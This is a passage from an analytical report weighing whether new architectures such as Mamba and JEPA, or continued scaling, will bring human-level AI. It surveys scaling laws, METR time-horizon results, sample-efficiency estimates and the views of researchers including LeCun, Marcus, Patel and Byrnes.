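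机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, a long interview in which the two founders explained their reasons. Tworek once believed that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial, error and reward, was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. Scores then rose as he had hoped, but reliability outside the laboratory did not keep pace. He attributes this to researchers building training tasks for the skills they want and then testing the model on similar tasks, so the scores are bound to improve. Users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that nobody trained the model for. When it fails on one of these, people collect the failures and retrain it, rather than the model learning from them itself.

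A model in use can take in new information in two ways, and Tworek finds both inadequate. A user can put the information in the prompt, but space there is limited, and the information is lost when the software compresses the conversation or the user starts a new one. Developers can also keep updating the parameters on new data, but this takes a lot of data and computing and can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants an architecture with its own procedure for learning while in use, which would determine what the model keeps and when it changes its behaviour.

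Anil also complains that transformers have limited depth. A transformer has between a few dozen and about a hundred layers, and it must start to answer after the last one, however hard the question. The same limit hampers state tracking. Writing out intermediate steps gets around it, but Anil regards that as a patch because harder problems then take more time and money. Neither founder thinks the next architecture has to discard the transformer entirely.

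Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the start-up Pathway, makes a similar case for what she calls "post-transformer" architectures. She told Ben Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that in 2023 and 2024 her team came to see context and memory as bottlenecks. In her view, transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience", and written-out reasoning is added on top. Pathway reports results for its model, BDH, on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. BDH has 150 million parameters, a tenth as many as the largest models in the Mamba-3 tests.

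Flapping Airplanes, another start-up, would change even more. According to The Decoder, the company estimates that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data to learn than current models do. To close that gap, it is considering new training goals and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Such changes would be a new paradigm in the sense used here.

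The founders are largely right about the problem. Parameters normally stay fixed after training, and prompts are a poor substitute for learning. But a list of what a new architecture should do is not evidence that anyone has one. Researchers have long worked on catastrophic forgetting, and 机器之心 notes that they still have no simple, reliable solution. The most striking claim about Core Automation, that its systems might need a hundredth of the data, comes from social media, according to Rzeczpospolita.

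### Whether the speakers' interests matter

Most of these people benefit if investors believe that a jump is close. Core Automation is seeking up to $500 million, according to a securities filing reported by Axios (2026), and Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million. According to Fortune (2024), the start-up Symbolica made a similar promise as early as April 2024, when it raised $33 million for a new architecture that it claimed would improve on transformers.

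Altman's interest is less clear. The Stanford Daily cites a projection that OpenAI would burn about $115 billion by 2029. A company spending that much on current methods benefits when people are confident in scaling, but the promise of another breakthrough might also please its investors.

None of this shows that the claims are false, but it is a reason to ask which of them can be checked without trusting the speaker. Anyone can confirm that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. The prediction that a new architecture will change this within five years can't be confirmed yet, and couldn't be even if Tworek had nothing to sell. His forecasting record is a better reason for caution than his funding, because in 2024 he was close to the best evidence available and still expected AGI too early.

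### Alexander's argument that a new paradigm need not mean a long delay

Scott Alexander, a blogger who isn't promoting an architecture of his own, thinks AGI isn't necessarily far away even if language models can never become AGI, though many people draw that conclusion. He makes this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026.

Alexander first asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. He arranges past discoveries in a family tree that runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to later methods for training chatbots and getting models to reason in steps. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Even LeCun, who rejects language models, expects to keep using deep learning. So the missing discovery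 may be about as large as the transformer, and Alexander estimates from the dates of past discoveries that another of that size could come within a few years.

He also argues that a new paradigm could reach its full effect faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but "most of that time was spent scaling up, and we've already scaled up". A laboratory that adopted a new paradigm in 2030 would already have enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

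Finally, he argues that new paradigms tend to take over when old ones stop producing gains. While language models still improve with scale, large laboratories won't risk much on anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the proposals they "already have lying around", and then he expects progress to resume where it left off.

The point about computing is strong, and it is the main way the next transition could differ from the last. But Alexander's list suggests that the five years before ChatGPT involved more than scaling. It includes using human ratings to train chatbots, which he dates to 2022, and step-by-step reasoning, which he dates to 2024. Researchers had to invent both before the transformer became as useful as it is now, and a new paradigm might also need new inventions.

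Computing hardware also has to suit the new design. Anil says an architecture that is better in theory but slow on real hardware has no practical value, and the designers of Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power to suit existing chips. A system that learns by acting in the world might have to wait for experience, and extra chips may not shorten the wait.

A few months also seems a short time to choose among the proposals. Tworek's difficulties at OpenAI fit Alexander's claim that laboratories neglect alternatives while scaling keeps working. But the neglected proposals have mostly been tested at small scale, so someone would still have to find out which of them work in large models.

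Even if Alexander is right on every point, his argument does not support the inference that Mamba's progress means human-level AI is near. He claims that needing a new paradigm would cause little delay, not that a new architecture would bring human-level AI sooner than the present trend implies. He advises forecasting by extending the progress of current language models, and small gains by Mamba would not change that forecast.

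### The hope that state space models would supply memory

When Mamba appeared in 2023, some of the excitement was about its memory, which doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, recorded an "emergency" episode about Mamba, with segments on inventing something better than the transformer, on "Giving AI memory" and on a "State Space Model Revolution".

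By July 2024 there was a second candidate, test-time training, which uses a small model as its memory and trains that model as it processes input. tportal's *Je li umjetna inteligencija pred prekretnicom*, a Croatian article that retells a TechCrunch report, said such systems might one day process billions of pieces of data, from words to video. Only two small research models existed then. The article said hopefully that both designs could make AI cheaper and more widespread, but it did not predict human-level AI.

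Mamba's inventors now make more modest claims for their design. They stress efficient text generation and expect developers to combine Mamba with attention. Tworek's objection to prompts also applies to Mamba, because its memory is limited and leaves the parameters unchanged. That memory uses fewer computing resources to keep track of the current text, but it does not provide the lasting learning that the start-ups say is missing.

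### Whether small gains are a sign of a large one

Altman, Sutskever, Tworek, Stamirowska and Alexander all give reasons why a large jump may come, but none of those reasons is the small, steady rise in Mamba's scores. Tworek even distrusts rising scores, because the tests resemble what the models were trained on.

Dubach comes closest to defending the second claim in print. He argues that a change of architecture is already under way, and his evidence includes hybrid models in commercial use, such as Jamba, which has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. He also cites mathematical proofs that the transformer has a "ceiling". But he expects a shift to a mixture that still includes attention, and he doesn't say that this shift will bring human-level AI. No serious writer appears to have defended that further claim in print.

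Dubach also concludes more from the proofs than they support. One shows that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, the computation needed for exact attention must grow with the square of the text's length, but this doesn't set a limit on intelligence. Another shows that any language model whose probabilities are well calibrated must sometimes state falsehoods, which would apply to Mamba as much as to a transformer.

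Dubach's other evidence is that AI systems have begun to search for better designs themselves. *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes one such system, ASI-Arch, which ran 1,773 experiments. It proposed changes to an existing design called DeltaNet, wrote the code, trained the models and used the results in its next attempts. This took about 20,000 hours of chip time and produced 105 architectures that did better than DeltaNet in tests at 340 million parameters. The best had an average score 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet's, while Mamba-2's was 0.34 points above.

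Picking winners from so many attempts tends to favour lucky results, but the five most promising designs kept their advantage at 1.3 billion parameters, including on six sets of questions that the search had not used. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it is less than one point. The strongest designs also shared the same idea of running several processing paths side by side and choosing among them for each input, so their gains may overlap, and 105 of them can't simply be added up. Automated search could make small gains arrive much faster, but this example doesn't show it finding a large one.

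A better argument for the second claim comes from the history of the transformer. Before 2017, translation systems already added attention to recurrent networks, and the transformer's inventors then removed the recurrence. Someone who had noticed how much attention helped would have had a clue to what came next. Today's hybrids could be a similar halfway stage, with attention eventually removed. But removing the older part improved the model in 2017, whereas models without attention have so far been markedly worse at extracting facts from documents.

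## The view that scale matters more than architecture

The hope for a new architecture rests largely on the jump in progress that followed the transformer's introduction in 2017. People who put scale first think the transformer mattered mainly because developers could make it very large and train it on ever more data. They may expect scaling to produce human-level AI by 2029, or they may expect to wait until 2060. Either way, Mamba's scores would not change their forecasts much.

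### Where the view comes from

The best-known statement of the view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks then did better with even less human knowledge and even more computing. Sutton attributed this pattern to computing getting steadily cheaper. He argued that built-in knowledge helps for the length of a typical research project but eventually gets in the way of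 methods that could use the extra computing.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, and Mamba has no more of that knowledge built in than a transformer does. Sutton praises methods that "continue to scale with increased computation", and an architecture can help a method do so. The essay therefore gives a reason to prefer designs that use compute well, but not to think that all such designs are equally good.

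A year later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how scale affects loss in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and the loss fell along a smooth curve. When compute (C) was divided optimally between model size and data, loss was proportional to C^(−0.050), so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent. They then varied the number and width of the layers while holding the number of parameters fixed. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

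On their curve, lowering the loss by three per cent takes (1/0.97)^(1/0.05), or about 1.8, times the compute. That is more than the 1.2-fold gain of the best Mamba-3 over the transformer. Some later work, which *Gemstones* (2025) reviews, also found that certain shapes do better than others.

Shape is also only one part of architecture. All the models in that comparison were transformers, so Kaplan and colleagues' evidence that shape hardly matters doesn't extend to the choice between a recurrent network and attention. When they trained LSTMs on the same text, the LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

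GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss fell about as far as the curve predicted. It could also do new tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), took this as support for the strong claim that once researchers have "a scalable architecture", they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it. Gwern contrasted this with a weaker claim, which he attributed to Google's DeepMind, that AI needs great scale but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

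The strong claim requires a reason to expect that learning to predict text will produce intelligence. Gwern argues that a model learns the easy regularities first, such as how often each letter appears, then learns words, and then which words occur together. After that, more and more of the remaining errors involve meaning. A model that guesses at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" makes a mistake that every reader notices, yet fixing it lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is another unit of loss). To remove the last errors, a model would have to keep track of who is still alive in a story and account for the fact that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer.

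If this is right, Mamba-3's small advantage in perplexity could matter more than it seems. But a transformer with 1.2 times the parameters would have the same advantage, so architecture has no special role in this argument. Gwern even thought that recurrent networks "probably would've worked" too, because the transformer seemed mostly to improve efficiency.

This view underrates efficiency. If one design needs twice the compute of another at every scale, a developer can pay the difference. But if the ratio keeps growing with scale, as it did for the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small models, the worse design eventually becomes unaffordable. The strong scaling hypothesis depends on already having an architecture that uses compute well, so it doesn't imply that architecture is unimportant.

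### From larger models to longer reasoning

For several years, scaling mostly meant pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. By May 2025, developers were putting much more compute into reinforcement learning, especially on tasks such as programming problems, where software can check the result, according to *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and Redwood Research attributes most of o3's improvement over o1 to this training.

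Such models reason in writing before they answer, so a user can also use more compute on a hard question without changing the model's parameters. Scaling now covers the model's size, the amount of practice it gets and the length of its reasoning.

This change gives supporters of scale a better reason to care about Mamba than they had in 2023. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write out huge numbers of attempts, so Mamba-3's faster text generation could allow more attempts during training and longer reasoning afterwards.

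### Compute growth and the length of tasks

Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year. Redwood Research, which cites this estimate, expected growth of about 3.5-fold a year from then on, because spending was growing about 2.6-fold a year and each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before. Part of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, and developers have little reason to keep lengthening them when better methods appear every few months.

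The most widely cited record of what models can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts. METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's values for recent models, gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later.

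Those figures are imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80 per cent, the horizons were only 49 and 70 minutes, a 1.4-fold increase between the two models, compared with 2.4-fold at the lower success rate.

The overall trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

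A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones. Difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the latest gains more impressive than some earlier ones, since they involve tasks longer than 30 minutes.

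*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report from MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

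Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the results. He reports that the length of the real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a computer can mark. Benchmark results are therefore good evidence that scaling works for programming and mathematics, but weaker evidence about other office work.

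### An acceleration that training compute doesn't explain

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so that models can be compared over several years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

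The estimated acceleration depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a fall to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Zvi Mowshowitz finds the result convincing and alarming, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

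If the acceleration is real, it counts against the simplest version of the scale view. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR tentatively estimates that about 80 per cent of it came from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their own work, which suggests that they found better methods faster. Anthropic has not disclosed those methods. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws with Jared Kaplan and later co-founded Anthropic, defended the secrecy in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

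The leading laboratories seldom publish their architectures, and between one model and the next they may change the design, the data and the training method as well as the amount of compute. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether changes of architecture contributed to progress. A chart of capability against compute shows that both rose, but not what the same compute would have achieved with the transformer of 2017.

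Redwood Research concluded in 2025 that most progress over the previous two years came from better algorithms. It guessed that these were worth a 4.5-fold increase in compute each year, more than the 3.5-fold growth it expected in compute itself. But the algorithmic improvements it listed include better training data, reinforcement learning and more efficient code as well as architecture. The estimate weakens the claim that scale explains nearly all progress, but it does not show that Mamba-like designs contributed much.

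The case for scale is partly supported by the fact that finding better methods also takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by experimental compute to the power of 0.45. If AI triples effective labour while experimental compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast, compared with three times as fast if both triple. Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand both, and assuming it did, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. The exponents are also assumed, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula. If he is right, large budgets pay for both larger models and the search for better designs, so the next important architecture might come from the companies with the most computing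 power.

### Whether scaling is slowing down

Scaling has always had diminishing returns, so steady progress requires compute budgets that keep multiplying. A slowdown would mean either that models now gain less from extra compute than past scaling trends predict, or that developers can no longer expand compute as fast as before.

The best evidence that models gain less from additional compute comes from pretraining. Redwood Research noted that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had the largest pretraining runs it knew of, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. Developers may have been running short of good text, or more training on good text may have stopped helping much. The results could also have causes specific to each model. OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively, and Grok 3 seemed too small for the amount of compute xAI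 reportedly used to train it.

Reinforcement learning could also run into limits, for instance if developers can't create enough varied tasks. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that results would keep improving smoothly for at least another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The publication Transformer finds "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working soon. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

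Past predictions that progress would stall have done poorly. The early sceptical post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that models would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". Models now do some of their best work in mathematics and programming. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, however, so the post may have been closer to the truth about the effect of simply enlarging a text predictor.

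A limit on the supply of compute is easier to foresee. Redwood Research expected growth in compute to slow by around 2029, because investors can't multiply their spending indefinitely and chip factories have limited capacity. It estimated that AI chips already took up about 15 per cent of that capacity. That share can double fewer than three times before reaching 100 per cent, and further growth would then require new factories or better chips. A slowdown around the end of the decade therefore seems more likely than one in the next year.

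### What the view predicts for Mamba

An architecture's gain can be converted into the time compute takes to grow by the same factor. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a gain of 1.2 amounts to ln(1.2)/ln(3.5) = 0.15 years, or about seven and a half weeks. A developer who keeps the transformer would catch up with the best Mamba-3 after waiting that long for more compute. The table also gives the wait for larger gains and for compute growth of only 1.5-fold a year. The gain of 1.6 is the higher estimate for Mamba-3, based on its benchmark accuracy, and the gain of 10 is hypothetical.

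| Compute-equivalent gain | Wait if compute grows 3.5-fold a year | Wait if compute grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.6 | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 22 months | 68 months |

If scaling leads to human-level AI at all, switching to Mamba-3 would bring it closer by a few weeks or months at the present pace of compute growth. Even a tenfold gain, far beyond anything Mamba has shown, would save less than two years at that pace. The same gain would save more time if scaling slowed, so architecture would matter most when progress was slowest.

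The calculation covers training only. On this view, Mamba layers should also make answers cheaper and allow longer inputs, which could make them worth adopting even if they never improved a model's scores. The table's figures hold only if the gain stays the same as models grow. An architecture whose lead grew with compute, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM seems to have, would save more time.

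## The view that these architectures lack what human-level intelligence needs

Supporters of scale treat a better architecture and more computing power as two ways to make a model predict text more accurately. Sceptics doubt that predicting text is enough for human-level intelligence. If something more is needed, Mamba lacks it as much as the transformer does, because both learn the same task from the same text.

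The sceptics disagree about what is missing, and therefore about how long it might take to find. Yann LeCun thinks AI systems have to learn how the physical world behaves. Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need explicit rules and symbols. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks the brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

### LeCun's case for learning from the world

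In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the mathematics olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. A ten-year-old can do that on the first try, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to handle new tasks with little or no training, so a long list of trained skills doesn't impress him.

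He thinks part of the problem is the data. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count, the child has taken in more data than the model, and hardly any of it was text. The count is crude, because what a child sees usually changes very little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes contain nothing new.

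LeCun also thinks that the way language models learn doesn't work for such data. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is limited, but the possible next images can't be listed in this way. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day. The ball's path is predictable, but the movement of each leaf isn't. A model that has to produce every pixel tends to average over the leaves' possible positions, which results in a blur.

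His alternative, JEPA, predicts a summary of the next image. An encoder turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, Enc(x), and turns the later scene y into another list, Enc(y). A predictor then tries to work out the second list from the first and from the action a, if there was one. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the result:

‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

Because the system doesn't have to redraw the scene, the encoder can keep the ball and drop the leaves. But the encoder can also produce the same list for every scene, which brings the error to zero without the system learning anything. Researchers call this failure collapse. LeCun's group prevents it by adding a second term to the training goal. One version, SIGReg, pushes the lists towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, so they can't all be the same.

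Once trained, such a system can plan. It encodes the current scene and the goal, runs a possible sequence of actions through the predictor, and measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. It then searches for the sequence that comes closest. LeCun says language-model agents go straight from a situation to an action and can't imagine the consequences. This claim is too strong for models that write out a plan and check it before acting, although they do both in words.

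### What JEPA has achieved

The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun still worked there. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes part of the paper's abstract. The system first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of actions, and then from a small amount of robot data. When it watched people in kitchens and predicted their next action, its five best guesses included the right one about 40 per cent of the time, beating earlier systems designed for that task. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command without having seen them before.

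The robot result supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn a good deal about the world by watching and then use what it learned to act. But moving an object is much easier than clearing a table. V-JEPA 2 also trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so it learns less efficiently than a child. Its encoder is a transformer. LeCun disagrees with the language-model companies about what a network should predict, and he could presumably use either attention or Mamba's layers to predict it.

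LeCun now pursues the idea at AMI Labs, a Paris company. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced $1.03 billion in funding and promised systems with persistent memory that can reason, plan and stay under control. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the company, then less than three months old, was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment. A central aim is planning at several levels. In LeCun's example, someone in a New York office wants to get to Paris. The top level chooses an airport and an airline, the next chooses a taxi or a train, and the lowest gets the person down to the street.

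The work is at an early stage. French Tech Journal, which follows the company, calls JEPA systems "notoriously fragile" to build. It describes LeWorldModel, from March 2026, as the first JEPA to train stably from raw pixels with only two terms in its training objective. LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters, a hundredth as many as the largest models in the Mamba-3 tests.

LeCun's most vivid examples also concern physical work, which this report's definition of human-level AI mostly excludes. A system could do an accountant's job without being able to load a dishwasher. World-model supporters answer that office work also involves breaking a large goal into steps and predicting their effects. Transformer notes that language models are often unreliable at this, though improving.

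LeCun has underestimated language models before. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so no language model, however large, would ever learn it. Within about a year, chatbots answered such questions correctly. People evidently write enough about the physical world for a model to infer much that they never spell out. This doesn't refute his weaker claim, quoted in Fortune (2025), that "just scaling up" language models won't produce human-level AI, but it makes his advice to avoid language models altogether seem riskier.

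### Marcus's case for symbols

In 2022 Marcus published a critique of scaling that called for new architectures. In 2026 he counted Sutskever, LeCun and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among those who no longer believe in pure scaling. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

A calculator program does long addition with a rule for carrying digits that works equally well for three digits and three hundred. A neural network learns addition from worked examples and may fail on numbers longer than those it has seen, much as small Mamba models failed to copy strings longer than those they were trained on. Marcus thinks reliable reasoning needs rules that hold for any input. Since Mamba adds no such rules, its scores shouldn't affect his view.

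Many researchers share some of this view. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 61.8 per cent of those who answered the question said that human-level reasoning would require at least 50 per cent symbolic methods. But only about 55 per cent of participants chose to answer questions about reasoning, and people who work on symbolic methods may have been more likely to do so.

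The older form of the proposal has a poor record. In the 1970s, according to Transformer, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Later, networks that learned from data did far better.

A newer reply is that language models already use symbolic tools. They call calculators, search databases, and write and run programs. Marcus could fairly say this confirms the value of symbols. But it also means part of his remedy is already available, so needing it wouldn't necessarily delay human-level AI by much. The remaining dispute is whether the rules must be part of the network or can stay in tools that it operates.

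### Learning on the job

Tworek wants a new architecture to supply continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. A new accountant, for example, asks where the firm keeps its invoices, makes a few mistakes, and after a month seldom needs help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Patel's argument that large firms have been slow to change their work because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of language models, not because managers are overcautious. According to The Decoder, the abilities that the AAAI panel found missing include continuous learning and a structured memory of past events.

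The usual reply is that a model can learn from its prompt. It can read a manual for an unfamiliar programming language and then write programs in that language, and software can save its notes for later sessions. This may be enough for many jobs, but it works less well for skills that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down.

### How much data a person needs

Continual learning would be less of a problem if models learned quickly. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gets from a given amount of data. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates how far models lag behind people on this measure. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, for 16 waking hours a day over 18 years, takes in about 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens,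 and he puts the gap at close to a million-fold.

That figure is near the upper end of his own range. The ratio is 50,000 with 10 trillion training tokens and reaches a million only with 200 trillion. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Frank (2023) estimated that models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children.

Some critics say evolution did most of the training before birth. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome would hold only about 0.75 gigabytes.) Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning, but the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model.

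Another objection, made by LeCun, is that people learn from sight and sound as well as words. He estimates that a small child has already received more data than a language model, and concludes that the model gets the wrong kind. Patel nearly contradicts him, putting a person's total sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than LeCun's bytes would suggest. Patel adds that people born blind or deaf grow up with the same general intelligence as anyone else. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, though blind and deaf people still learn by handling objects and acting on the world, which language models mostly don't do.

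Could much larger models close the gap? The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. He answers with a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, known as Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. If a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The model could then match that loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text, which Patel rounds to ten. Size alone therefore can't close a gap of many thousandfold, at least for models that learn as current ones do.

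By the same formula, the transformer in the Mamba-3 tests would have needed about 1.3 times as much data to match the best Mamba-3. This is a rough estimate that uses the Chinchilla constants, which come from different text. It would take nearly 50 gains of that size, multiplied together, to make up a factor of a million.

The best objection to Patel's comparison is about what counts as learning. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, a forum thread started by crescit_eundo (2026), one reader argued that the fair comparison is between an educated person and a trained model that sees a few examples in its prompt. On that comparison, both can learn from one or two examples. Patel's essay offers a partial answer, which is that developers still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming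 language. A model may also attempt one practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

Patel doubts that poor sample efficiency prevents most automation. A company can train a model once, at enormous cost, and spread that cost over billions of uses. He thinks this works for common tasks but less well for jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. If that works, the gap in sample efficiency could close without any human discovering how.

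### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks the gap suggests that a much better way of learning exists. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units that start with more or less random connections, and it learns everything from speech to rocket engineering, which evolution can't have prepared it for. He infers that the cortex runs a general learning algorithm, simple enough for the genome to specify, and that language models lack it. He thinks they get most of their ability from imitating human writing, and he doesn't expect them ever to build a billion-dollar company from scratch without human help.

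He guesses that a human-level system with the right algorithm could run on a single gaming graphics card, and could even be trained on one with a thousandth of the compute that developers spent on language models in 2022. It would learn continually, as people do.

On this view, human-level AI could arrive with little warning. A language model is useful long before it matches an expert, because it imitates experts from the start. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, and few people would pay attention until it could do something language models can't. By then, Byrnes argues, most of the difficult research would be over. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, needed little extra work to go from good human play to far beyond it. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from its first impressive results to far above human level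 in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run.

He has usually put such AI 5 to 25 years away. If he is right that it requires a new algorithm, Mamba could improve every year without bringing it closer, and someone could discover that algorithm in a year when Mamba made no progress.

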